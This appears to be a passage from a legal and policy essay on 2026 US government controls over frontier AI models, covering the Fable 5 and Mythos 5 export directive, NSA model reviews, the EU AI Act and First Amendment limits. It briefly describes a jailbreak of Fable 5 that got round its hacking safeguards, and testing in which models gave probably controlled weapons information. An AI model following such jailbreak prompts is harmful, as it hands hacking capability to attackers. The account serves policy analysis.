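1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified benchmarks, which are secret tests of how well an AI model can hack.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
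4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days of early access and that some people in the industry had wanted 14 days. The whole scheme is voluntary, and under section 3(c) it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

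Axios took this to mean that the order barred mandatory licensing, but the order only prevents officials from basing a licensing scheme on that section. It leaves their powers under other laws unchanged. A further difficulty is that the benchmarks are classified, so AI developers learn only what the agencies choose to share about the test, whereas aircraft makers can read the standard their designs have to meet.

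The order did not give the NSA access to all AI models. By late August, the agency's deputy director was saying that it wanted this access, though he would not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon discovered a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting it that got around the safeguards.

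Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every company's leading models. The next day the White House called Anthropic at about 1 p.m. (eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*), and officials gave the company 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

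Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to impose a licence requirement on one named company, as it did with Nvidia in 2022. He ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

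The ban applied to foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably tell which users were American, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, Americans included.

Lutnick cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking ability gave the department a factual basis for seeing such a risk. But the risk that the models will reach China does not obviously justify requiring a licence for a Canadian in Toronto or a German engineer in San Francisco.

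It is also doubtful that the department was regulating an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 from abroad sends it a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it lacked that power. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

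### Security or leverage

The government gave its reasons mostly on social media and through unnamed officials. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Mythos*, adds that senior officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of requests. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

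Anthropic and the government already distrusted each other. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

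Anthropic thought the jailbreak was trivial. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix any flaws, and warned that recalling every model with such a weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

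Two weeks later Anthropic published test results to support its case. In one instance, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, removing Fable 5 did almost nothing to reduce the risk from this technique, so r in the expected-harm inequality was close to zero. Hundreds of millions of users lost access to the model. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in this result, but other companies can repeat them.

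The government's better argument is that one small jailbreak may be a sign of larger ones to come. Fable 5 had all of Mythos 5's abilities behind its safeguards, and Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of them. That risk could have justified delaying the launch, but it is harder to see why it justified a 90-minute deadline three days later, when government testers had already spent weeks examining the safeguards.

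Some critics suspected a political motive. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the directive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied that the directive was linked to Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon, though he had accused the company of being "woke" and of frightening people about AI to win favourable regulation.

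The best evidence that the government was not pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic is that OpenAI soon faced restrictions too. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners. Sam Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". But the government only made a request of OpenAI, while it gave Anthropic an order with penalties attached. Lutnick did not state the danger in his letter, so it does not help settle the question.

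Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A member of Parliament complained that British hospitals had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable.

On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of a new model and advertised it as free of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat this as a response to the directive. Z.ai is very unlikely to have trained the model overnight, but it could have changed its advertising in that time.

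### The terms of release

Lutnick relaxed the controls on 26 June. His second letter exempted more than 100 American institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from needing a licence for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described this as the beginnings of a regime under which the government controls the release of frontier models. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

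On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

- look for security risks and deal with them without waiting for a complaint;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. On the day Lutnick lifted the controls, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

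Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded the government (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The 2022 letter to Nvidia led within weeks to a published rule, while the letters to Anthropic led to promises by one company covering models that do not exist yet. The letters to Anthropic resemble the Atomic Energy Commission's requests to centrifuge companies in the 1960s, except that this time the government had already shown what it would do to a company that refused. Anthropic now wants "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers.

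### The supply-chain designation

The quarrel that Sacks mentioned began over a contract that the Pentagon wanted to cover any lawful use of Anthropic's models, while Anthropic wanted it to rule out mass surveillance inside the United States and the control of autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, the Trump administration told every federal agency to stop using the company's models. It also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which stopped defence contractors from using the models on Pentagon work. According to Herrera and Nolan, the government had never before applied that label to an American business.

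Courts have reached conflicting decisions. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a designation under one statute was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

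The government's worry is reasonable, because an army should not depend on software that a supplier could change or restrict during a war it disapproved of. But the Pentagon could have met that concern by buying from someone else, as any dissatisfied customer can. The designation went further by restricting what other companies could use.

The majority's argument also applies to nearly every AI company, since any developer can alter its own models, but the administration used the label only against the one that had publicly refused its terms. In April, while the designation was in force, national security agencies were working with Anthropic to decide who should get Mythos to protect American infrastructure. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) notes that by June one part of the government considered the company too dangerous for official use,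 while another thought foreigners should not have access to its models because they were too dangerous.

This gives other companies a reason to avoid publicly disagreeing with a government that reviews their models, although it doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite. The vendors who spoke to the National Research Council in 1996 similarly kept quiet about encryption licences.

### Unpublished reviews and the Clayton task force

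Some of the government's reviews leave no public record. VandeHei reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people know and sometimes slows their release. He wrote that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that it is not entirely clear why it keeps this quiet. The pause in cryptography research also began with private requests.

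VandeHei does not identify the models or the law under which officials rejected them. The June order cannot be that law, because it makes early access voluntary and disclaims any power to license. Companies may comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. VandeHei points out that the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and skill to attack a leading model and see what it can do, which is a good reason for it to do the testing. Some secrecy may also be justified, since announcing that a certain model had failed would show spies which company to steal from. But neither point justifies concealing the fact that the government rejects models or the legal authority it relies on to do so.

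On 4 October, Trump announced a new AI task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, days after AI company executives signed a voluntary accord on policing themselves. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it, and VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role almost certainly helped him get the job. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the task force's other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office.

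The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers to report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The Pentagon's Emil Michael is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems.

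This task force has so far relied on warnings, although a duty to report accidents is ordinary regulation that airlines have long been under. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force's leaders told AI companies they would not tolerate late reports, half-hearted fixes or attempts to dodge responsibility. Their first meeting did not discuss any new law or rule, and Trump describes the companies' accord as "morally binding". Companies therefore have no published rule that defines a late report of a jailbreak or sets a penalty for one.

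### The European Union's statute

The European Union set out its powers over AI in a published law, the AI Act of 2024. The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and imposes extra duties on the developers of any that could cause large-scale harm. These developers must assess the risks, test their models by attacking them, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations could cause such harm, though its developer can argue otherwise.

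Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, it must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to reply. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

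The Commission could in principle take a model such as Fable 5 off the European market. Its powers are still regulation rather than an exception to liberal commitments, for the same reasons as American drug approval. The rules apply to every developer, whatever its nationality or politics, and nobody has to keep the Commission's order secret.

The law is also slow, and the powers are too new for anyone to know how well they work. Graylin and Rosenwasser think Europe shows the risks of over-regulation because it has almost no frontier technology companies, a problem made worse by a shortage of venture capital. They also point out that China has for years required a security assessment before any public release and still has a fast-moving industry. China censors its models' output, so its system is not an example for a liberal state, but it suggests that review before release need not stop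 progress.

With a few exceptions, the European law does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it probably does not cover unreleased models such as those that hacked Hugging Face. The law is published and includes a right of appeal, whereas in the United States the NSA reviews unreleased models under rules that only people in the government and a few companies have seen.

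## Whether American courts would allow secrecy and licensing for AI

No American court has decided whether the June directive on Anthropic's models was lawful. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, argued in a complaint quoted by War on the Rocks that the directive "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably ...". The suit ended without a ruling after foreign users regained access to the models, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

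Lawyers have to reason from older cases about magazines, films and encryption. The First Amendment probably protects research papers, source code, model weights and model outputs to different degrees, so courts may uphold a rule for one and strike down the same rule for another.

### Research papers and algorithms

A paper that explains a better way to train a model is ordinary scientific writing and has the strongest protection of the four. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint. A court would presume this unconstitutional unless the government showed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. Their doubts about its legality are somewhat more credible because both call research classification a sound policy, and Scher helped write the draft treaty to halt superintelligence.

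Suppose a researcher finds a method that halves the computation needed to train a model. For her paper to lead to a catastrophe, someone else would have to read it, obtain chips, train a dangerous model, and misuse it or lose control of it. Damage that depends on so many later choices is hardly direct or immediate. A paper containing a working attack on a cipher that banks still use is much closer to the troopship example in *Near*. A judge might well uphold a temporary order against publishing the attack while banks replace the cipher.

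Mark and Scher likewise expect that whether courts uphold a scheme will depend on how specific it is. They add that courts might protect a company's research less than a university's. That seems doubtful, because the weaker standard for commercial speech mostly applies to advertising, and company funding does not make a scientific paper an advertisement.

The government can more easily restrict what people publish if they have promised to keep secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ordered a former CIA officer to give the government his book profits because he had broken an agreement to submit his manuscripts for review, even though the government had conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed nothing classified. If the NSA makes clearances a condition of code-breaking research, it will probably ask for a similar promise. It is less clear that the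 agency could demand one from mathematicians who use none of its secrets.

### Source code

*Junger* protects source code in four states. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware took a narrower view in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026). Defense Distributed publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol. New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who was not a licensed gun maker, and the company argued that all code is speech.

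Krause held that the First Amendment covers code only when the particular use communicates ideas. She rejected *Junger*'s comparison with a musical score, because playing music is always expressive, whereas a program can carry out a task that expresses nothing. Under her test, a court considers whether people can read the code, how they use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it conveys. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files did and it had turned down a chance to add the details, so the court never applied the test to a gun file.

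Under that test, training code is probably speech when a researcher posts it so that colleagues can check her method, but probably not when it is running on a company's servers. The government may be able to restrict code even when it is speech. In 2001 another appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech and still upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to satisfy than strict scrutiny. The government must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the rule must not burden much more speech than necessary.

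Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey at first chose not to reply, but it filed a response on 25 November after the Court requested one, according to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). The justices have not yet decided whether to hear the case.

### Model weights

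In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that model weights fall well outside the First Amendment because they serve mainly as instructions to a machine. A programmer can read a page of source code, but even a skilled engineer learns nothing from reading a model's billions of weights. Borrowing an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr, Rozenshtein says that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech.

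Mark and Scher agree, and compare model weights with object code. But they overstate the precedent when they write that the court in *Bernstein* declined to protect object code. As Krause notes, the judges expressed no opinion on whether the code was protected, because they had no evidence about how people used it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) replied to this reasoning in June 2026, after the directive. It argues that software is more than a functional tool and that "freedom of expression requires access to these tools". It accepts that the dangers of hacking may justify limited rules, provided they are rational and apply evenly.

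This argument would work even if nobody could read weights, because it concerns what people do with a model. Rozenshtein concedes part of it. He writes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though no player reads its object code, and that a control on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models. In 2024 he answered that most people use closed models over the internet and do not need the weights. But in June the government's directive led Anthropic to cut off that kind of access, so his answer now holds only while officials leave other good models available.

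His argument is harder to apply to scientists who study models. He likens weights to the raw output of a seismograph and says that people mainly use them to run the model. That is true of a frontier model, but less obviously true of a tiny one that a laboratory publishes so that others can study how it works. Congress could exempt small models, and courts would then probably uphold a ban limited to the most capable weights.

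### Model outputs

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model as that person's speech, even if the model garbles what she meant. They doubt that courts will treat the model itself as a speaker. Readers also have rights, and in 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by mail without asking whether its foreign authors had any rights.

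The few rulings so far are tentative. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son. She was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, though she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review her reasoning.

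An AI model might work out a secret feature of a nuclear bomb from public physics. Because the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data covers "all data" on the design of nuclear weapons, the model's answer could be Restricted Data from the moment it appeared. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that the law would treat such an answer as an illegal communication of Restricted Data. They suggest that with a closed model, only the answer might be secret, since the company can filter what users see. With an open model, the weights might be born secret too, because anyone could extract the information and nobody could recall it.

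Prosecutors would still have to show that the company intended harm or had reason to expect it. Zhang and Henderson point out that Judge Warren inferred this from the danger of Morland's article, and that AI companies have publicly warned that their models may help people build weapons. If prosecutors could use those warnings as evidence of guilt, companies would have good reason to stop publishing them.

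Zhang and Henderson's prediction of liability seems too confident. How far the Act applies to private discoveries is still unsettled, and the 1998 regulation would require a written decision about the model's answer. Because models make mistakes, a prosecutor would also have to confirm that the answer was right, which would repeat the government's error in the *Progressive* case. Zhang and Henderson end by asking whether restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct secrets. They also warn that the Act may override state laws on the same danger.

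Export rules cover far more subjects. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that these rules define controlled information by what it helps people make, regardless of who or what produced it. The Law Reform Institute, with an expert on the arms export rules, asked models from four leading American developers about several kinds of weapon. Without any jailbreak, every model gave probably controlled information in at least one category. Nobody built the items to check whether the answers were correct.

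On Just Security's reading, the company that runs the model is the exporter under export-control law, and it can face civil penalties even if a user tricked the model into answering. The exemption for published information may not protect the company, because a model can combine public facts into something new, and an answer to one person is not a publication. But compliance is difficult, because a company cannot reliably tell a Canadian user from a Russian one, and an expert may need hours to classify a single answer.

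If an AI's answer is also the user's speech, requiring a licence for it looks like the scheme that Judge Fletcher struck down in *Bernstein*. The Export Control Reform Act still exempts licensing decisions from the statute under which courts normally review agencies, though people can bring constitutional claims. In 2020, the Second Circuit dismissed a challenge to the arms export rules without deciding the constitutional question, because the plaintiff, Stagg, no longer faced any risk from the licensing rules.

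Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the June directive a strained use of the export rules because it covered all foreign access instead of singling out dangerous answers. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The department could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on Fable's answers. But its rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

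### Licensing the release of models

Courts are more likely to allow licensing of model releases than secrecy for research. Mark and Scher would require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, as makers of drugs, aircraft and reactors do. Congress would have to pass a new law, because the Supreme Court expects clear statutory authority for powers of great economic and political importance. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) also wants Congress to set the standards and process, although he found the legal framework behind the June directive plausible on its face.

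Mark and Scher underrate a difficulty with the comparison to drugs. A drug company has to prove its product is safe, but under *Freedman* the censor bears the burden of proof. If a court treated the release of a model as speech, the agency would have to justify any refusal to a judge quickly, and thorough testing could easily take longer than the few days a film censor needs.

The agency might escape these requirements by licensing models based on their actions instead of the content they produce. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system that ignores content does not need all the *Freedman* safeguards, though it still needs clear standards and effective review by a court. An agency would be regulating conduct if it refused a licence because a model could break into hospital computers on its own, but if it refused because the model explains how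 viruses spread, it would be judging content and would probably face strict scrutiny as well.

Congress may also be unable to keep the licensing body independent. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the leaders of agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission at will. The newsletter *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes Ben Rossen's warning that the president could do the same to the leaders of a commission that licensed frontier models. It also predicts that even if a sweeping free-speech victory barred officials from restricting how people use models, officials would instead stop companies from training them or people from obtaining them.

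### How far courts defer

Judges usually give weight to the government's view of a foreign danger, especially when Congress shares it. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made it a crime to teach designated terrorist groups even peaceful skills, such as petitioning the United Nations. In January 2025 the Court unanimously upheld a statute that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, accepting Congress's prediction about how China might use Americans' data. Courts would probably treat a statute restricting the export of frontier AI models' weights similarly.

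Courts defer less to officials who appear to be punishing a critic. In the August ruling against one of the Pentagon's supply-chain designations, Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The appeals court that upheld the other designation in September was much more willing to accept the security argument.

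An otherwise lawful licensing system can be abused in the same way. This year a federal judge blocked the Federal Communications Commission from taking licensing action against the broadcaster ABC because the action probably violated the First Amendment (First Amendment Encyclopedia's *ABC v. FCC* (2026)). Officials had criticised Anthropic openly, which helped the company prove their motive. A developer that received a secret letter without reasons would have much less evidence of motive to show a judge.

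### Lawful and justified

Courts judge these measures largely by how directly they affect expression, which is a poor guide to how much good the measures would do. Congress could probably ban American companies from publishing frontier model weights, but the ban would remove little risk while Chinese weights remain available. A paper on cheaper training might do more to spread dangerous AI, yet a judge would probably allow its publication because the harm is uncertain. Someone who accepts the expected-harm argument could think the judge was wrong about the danger but applied the law correctly.

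Many measures also end or continue without a court ruling. The companies that paused their cryptography research have shown no wish to sue, and a hospital that uses the affected ciphers would struggle to prove that the pause harmed it. The June directive lasted 18 days (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Legion sued on the eleventh day. Officials can therefore impose a restriction of doubtful legality, obtain the promises they want from a company, and lift the restriction before a court decides whether it was legal.

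## Criteria for judging a claim of exception

Because a restriction can achieve its purpose before any court rules on it, the first people to judge it are usually officials, legislators, reporters and the companies it affects. They need criteria they can apply within days. The history of nuclear secrecy, encryption and biology supports eight:

1. Officials name a specific harm and support it with evidence that outsiders with access can test.
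2. Ordinary law could not repair the harm afterwards.
3. The restriction would remove a worthwhile share of the risk, given the chokepoints and what rivals can do.
4. Defenders would lose no more from it than attackers.
5. It covers the narrowest possible object, and controls material before knowledge.
6. The legislature has authorised it.
7. An independent body that can see the secrets reviews it.
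8. It expires automatically, and whoever wants to renew it has to make the case again.

Some of the eight criteria matter more than others, so a restriction can't be judged by counting how many it meets. A restriction that does nothing about the danger isn't worth any loss of liberty, however good its procedures. A useful restriction with poor procedures is easier to fix, since a legislature can add court review or an expiry date.

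### Precedents and objections

The National Research Council's 1996 study of encryption is a good precedent for letting outsiders test secret evidence, since most of its members heard the classified case for controls and still recommended relaxing them. But the agency making the claim often decides whom to clear, so it can choose sympathetic outsiders. Congress could name the reviewers itself, but the agency would still have a lot of influence over which documents they saw.

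The precedent for the criterion of irreparable harm is the troopship example in *Near v. Minnesota*. Every death is irreparable, and societies tolerate thousands of road deaths a year under ordinary law, so the criterion might exclude almost nothing unless it means harm so large, or so hard to contain, that recalls, compensation and punishment no longer help much. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide in one evening, but nobody can recall model weights that people have downloaded. A government therefore has a better case for delaying the publication of weights than for delaying the release of a model that stays on its developer's computers.

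The centrifuge shows why a restriction has to work. Four American companies gave up their research at the Atomic Energy Commission's request, but A.Q. Khan took European designs. Critics of this criterion say it gives every country an excuse, since each can point to a rival who would carry on. They can also cite a good counterexample from 1974, when laboratories around the world stopped certain gene-splicing experiments because eleven scientists in the United States asked them to. Restraint can persuade others, but anyone who relies on that should offer evidence that the others will follow. American and Chinese AI companies trust one another far less now than molecular biologists did in 1974.

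Export-grade encryption is the obvious precedent for counting the losses to defenders. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, adds the case of Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method for generating the random numbers used to make encryption keys. Anyone who had chosen certain constants in the method could predict its output. The Snowden leaks of 2013 exposed the NSA's secret influence on the standard, and NIST later withdrew it. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that intruders had altered its firewalls, which used Dual_EC_DRBG. Researchers found that the intruders had substituted their own constant, which would have let them read customers' traffic.

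Attackers can gain more than defenders from a published flaw if repairs are slow. This is a sound reason to delay publication while the owners make repairs, but a much weaker reason to stop looking for flaws. Many security researchers already give software makers about ninety days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

The example of the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports controlling material first, because its inspectors count uranium and plutonium and leave physicists alone. But material controls can become intrusive too. Russell Ayres expected a plutonium economy to need informers and warrantless searches, and the draft treaty on superintelligence might eventually require governments to monitor home computers. Controlling material first is a sensible starting point, but officials should also count how many people each version of the controls would affect.

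In *Greene v. McElroy*, the Supreme Court refused to let the government take away an engineer's livelihood through a procedure that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised. A vote makes somebody answerable for a power, but legislatures can still authorise bad powers, as Congress did when it wrote "all data" into the Atomic Energy Act and "detrimental to the national security" into the Invention Secrecy Act.

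Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal is a useful precedent for independent review. Its judges could examine the secret order to Apple, and they ruled that the government could no longer hide the order's existence. Critics object that judges who hear only the government's side, in private, rarely refuse it. The American court that approves secret surveillance turned down about a dozen of some 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, although it made officials change others. Since 2015 the court has been able to hear from outsiders with security clearance who argue for privacy and civil liberties.

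Expiry dates helped end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, when Congress had to vote on it. They do little to limit patent secrecy orders, which the agencies themselves renew.

### The precedents compared

| Instrument | Commitment suspended | Harm claimed | Legal authority | Limits | How it ended | Later judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear secrecy from creation, 1946 | Publication, enterprise | Spread of nuclear weapons | Statute | Prosecutors must show intent or reason to expect harm | Still in force | Contested: it may have slowed the spread, or control of material may have mattered more |
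| Order against *The Progressive*, 1979 | Publication | Faster spread of hydrogen bombs | Atomic Energy Act | Provisional; a judge heard both sides | A newspaper printed the same information | Contested: futile in the end, but defensible to some as a stopgap |
| Patent secrecy orders, 1951 | Publication, due process | Damage to national security | Statute | Yearly renewal by the agency | Still in force | Contested: review is weak, but outsiders can't judge most of the secrets |
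| Review of cryptography papers, 1981 | Publication, by consent | Lost intelligence, weaker American codes | None; voluntary | Authors could refuse | Lost importance as the field grew | Little harm, probably little good |
| Encryption export licences, to 2000 | Publication, enterprise, privacy | Unreadable foreign and criminal messages | Statute, later emergency powers | Few; little court review | Government relaxed most controls | Contested: some years of easier spying, at a lasting cost to web security |
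| Clipper key escrow, 1993 | Privacy | Calls that police cannot tap | Executive policy | Warrants; two agencies held the keys | Hardly anyone bought it | Generally judged a failure |
| British order to Apple, 2025 | Privacy, public government | Backups that police cannot read | Statute | A judge approves each notice | Lawsuit pending | Too early |
| Gene-splicing pause, 1974 | Inquiry, by consent | Escaped bacteria that cause disease | None; voluntary | Two types of experiment | Safety rules replaced it after seven months | Contested: widely praised, but scientists alone decided |
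| Virus funding pause, 2014 | Inquiry | A pandemic from a laboratory | Control of grants | Exemptions, but no end date | A review procedure replaced it in 2017 | Contested: experts disagree enormously about the risk |
| Oppenheimer's clearance hearing, 1954 | Due process | Leaks of nuclear secrets | Statute | A hearing, with secret files | Government vacated the decision in 2022 | Unfair procedure, as the government now accepts |
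| China Initiative, 2018 | Equal treatment, due process | Theft of technology | Criminal law | Ordinary trials | Justice Department ended it in 2022 | Contested: some spying was real, but many academic cases collapsed |

The two oldest exceptions still in force, nuclear secrecy and patent secrecy orders, rest on statutes with no expiry date. Legislation makes an exception more legitimate but also harder to remove, so a law that creates one should also set a date for it to end. The gene-splicing pause was much shorter than the virus funding pause, probably because its organisers had limited it to a few experiments and were already planning the meeting where it would be replaced.

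The table probably makes exceptions look worse than they are, because failures draw more lawsuits and historical research. If an agency kept a dangerous discovery secret and no harm followed, the public may never have heard of it.

### When proof might come too late

The main objection to these criteria is that a government may not be able to prove a catastrophe is coming until it has happened. Mark and Scher point out that the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon, then the deadliest aviation accident. They argue that responding to misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals conflict with people's, only after a disaster may be too late.

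A demand for full proof would be dangerous, but a government needs much less proof for a short restraint than for a standing one. Suppose a company is about to publish a model's weights, and a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. A ten-day delay would do 1 unit of harm through lost use and 1 through expected abuse of the power to delay. Testers have an even chance of finding the fatal flaw in that time, and finding it would prevent the catastrophe. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.4%.

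A ten-year ban on the same model would remove the whole risk. At the same daily rate, the lost use would come to 365 units, and a power that lasts so long might add 35 in expected abuse. The ban is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is above 40%. An official with good evidence of a 1% chance has a strong case for the delay but a very weak one for the ban. If the catastrophe were a thousand times worse, the ban would be justified too, unless the harm from abuse also grew. A short restraint therefore doesn't remove the problem of enormous stakes, but it does give someone time to check the numbers.

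A statute could require more scrutiny the longer a restraint lasts. For example, one senior official could stop a release for ten days on a sworn statement of the specific danger. A judge who had seen the evidence could extend that to thirty days, and then to ninety once outside experts had tested the evidence. Any longer restraint would need a vote of the legislature.

Short restraints tend to last longer than planned, as the flu researchers' 60-day halt and the funding suspension of 2025 both did. The restraint therefore has to lapse on its expiry date, even if officials haven't finished their work. The drawback is that something dangerous might eventually be released because a committee was slow, but without this rule the committee has little reason to hurry.

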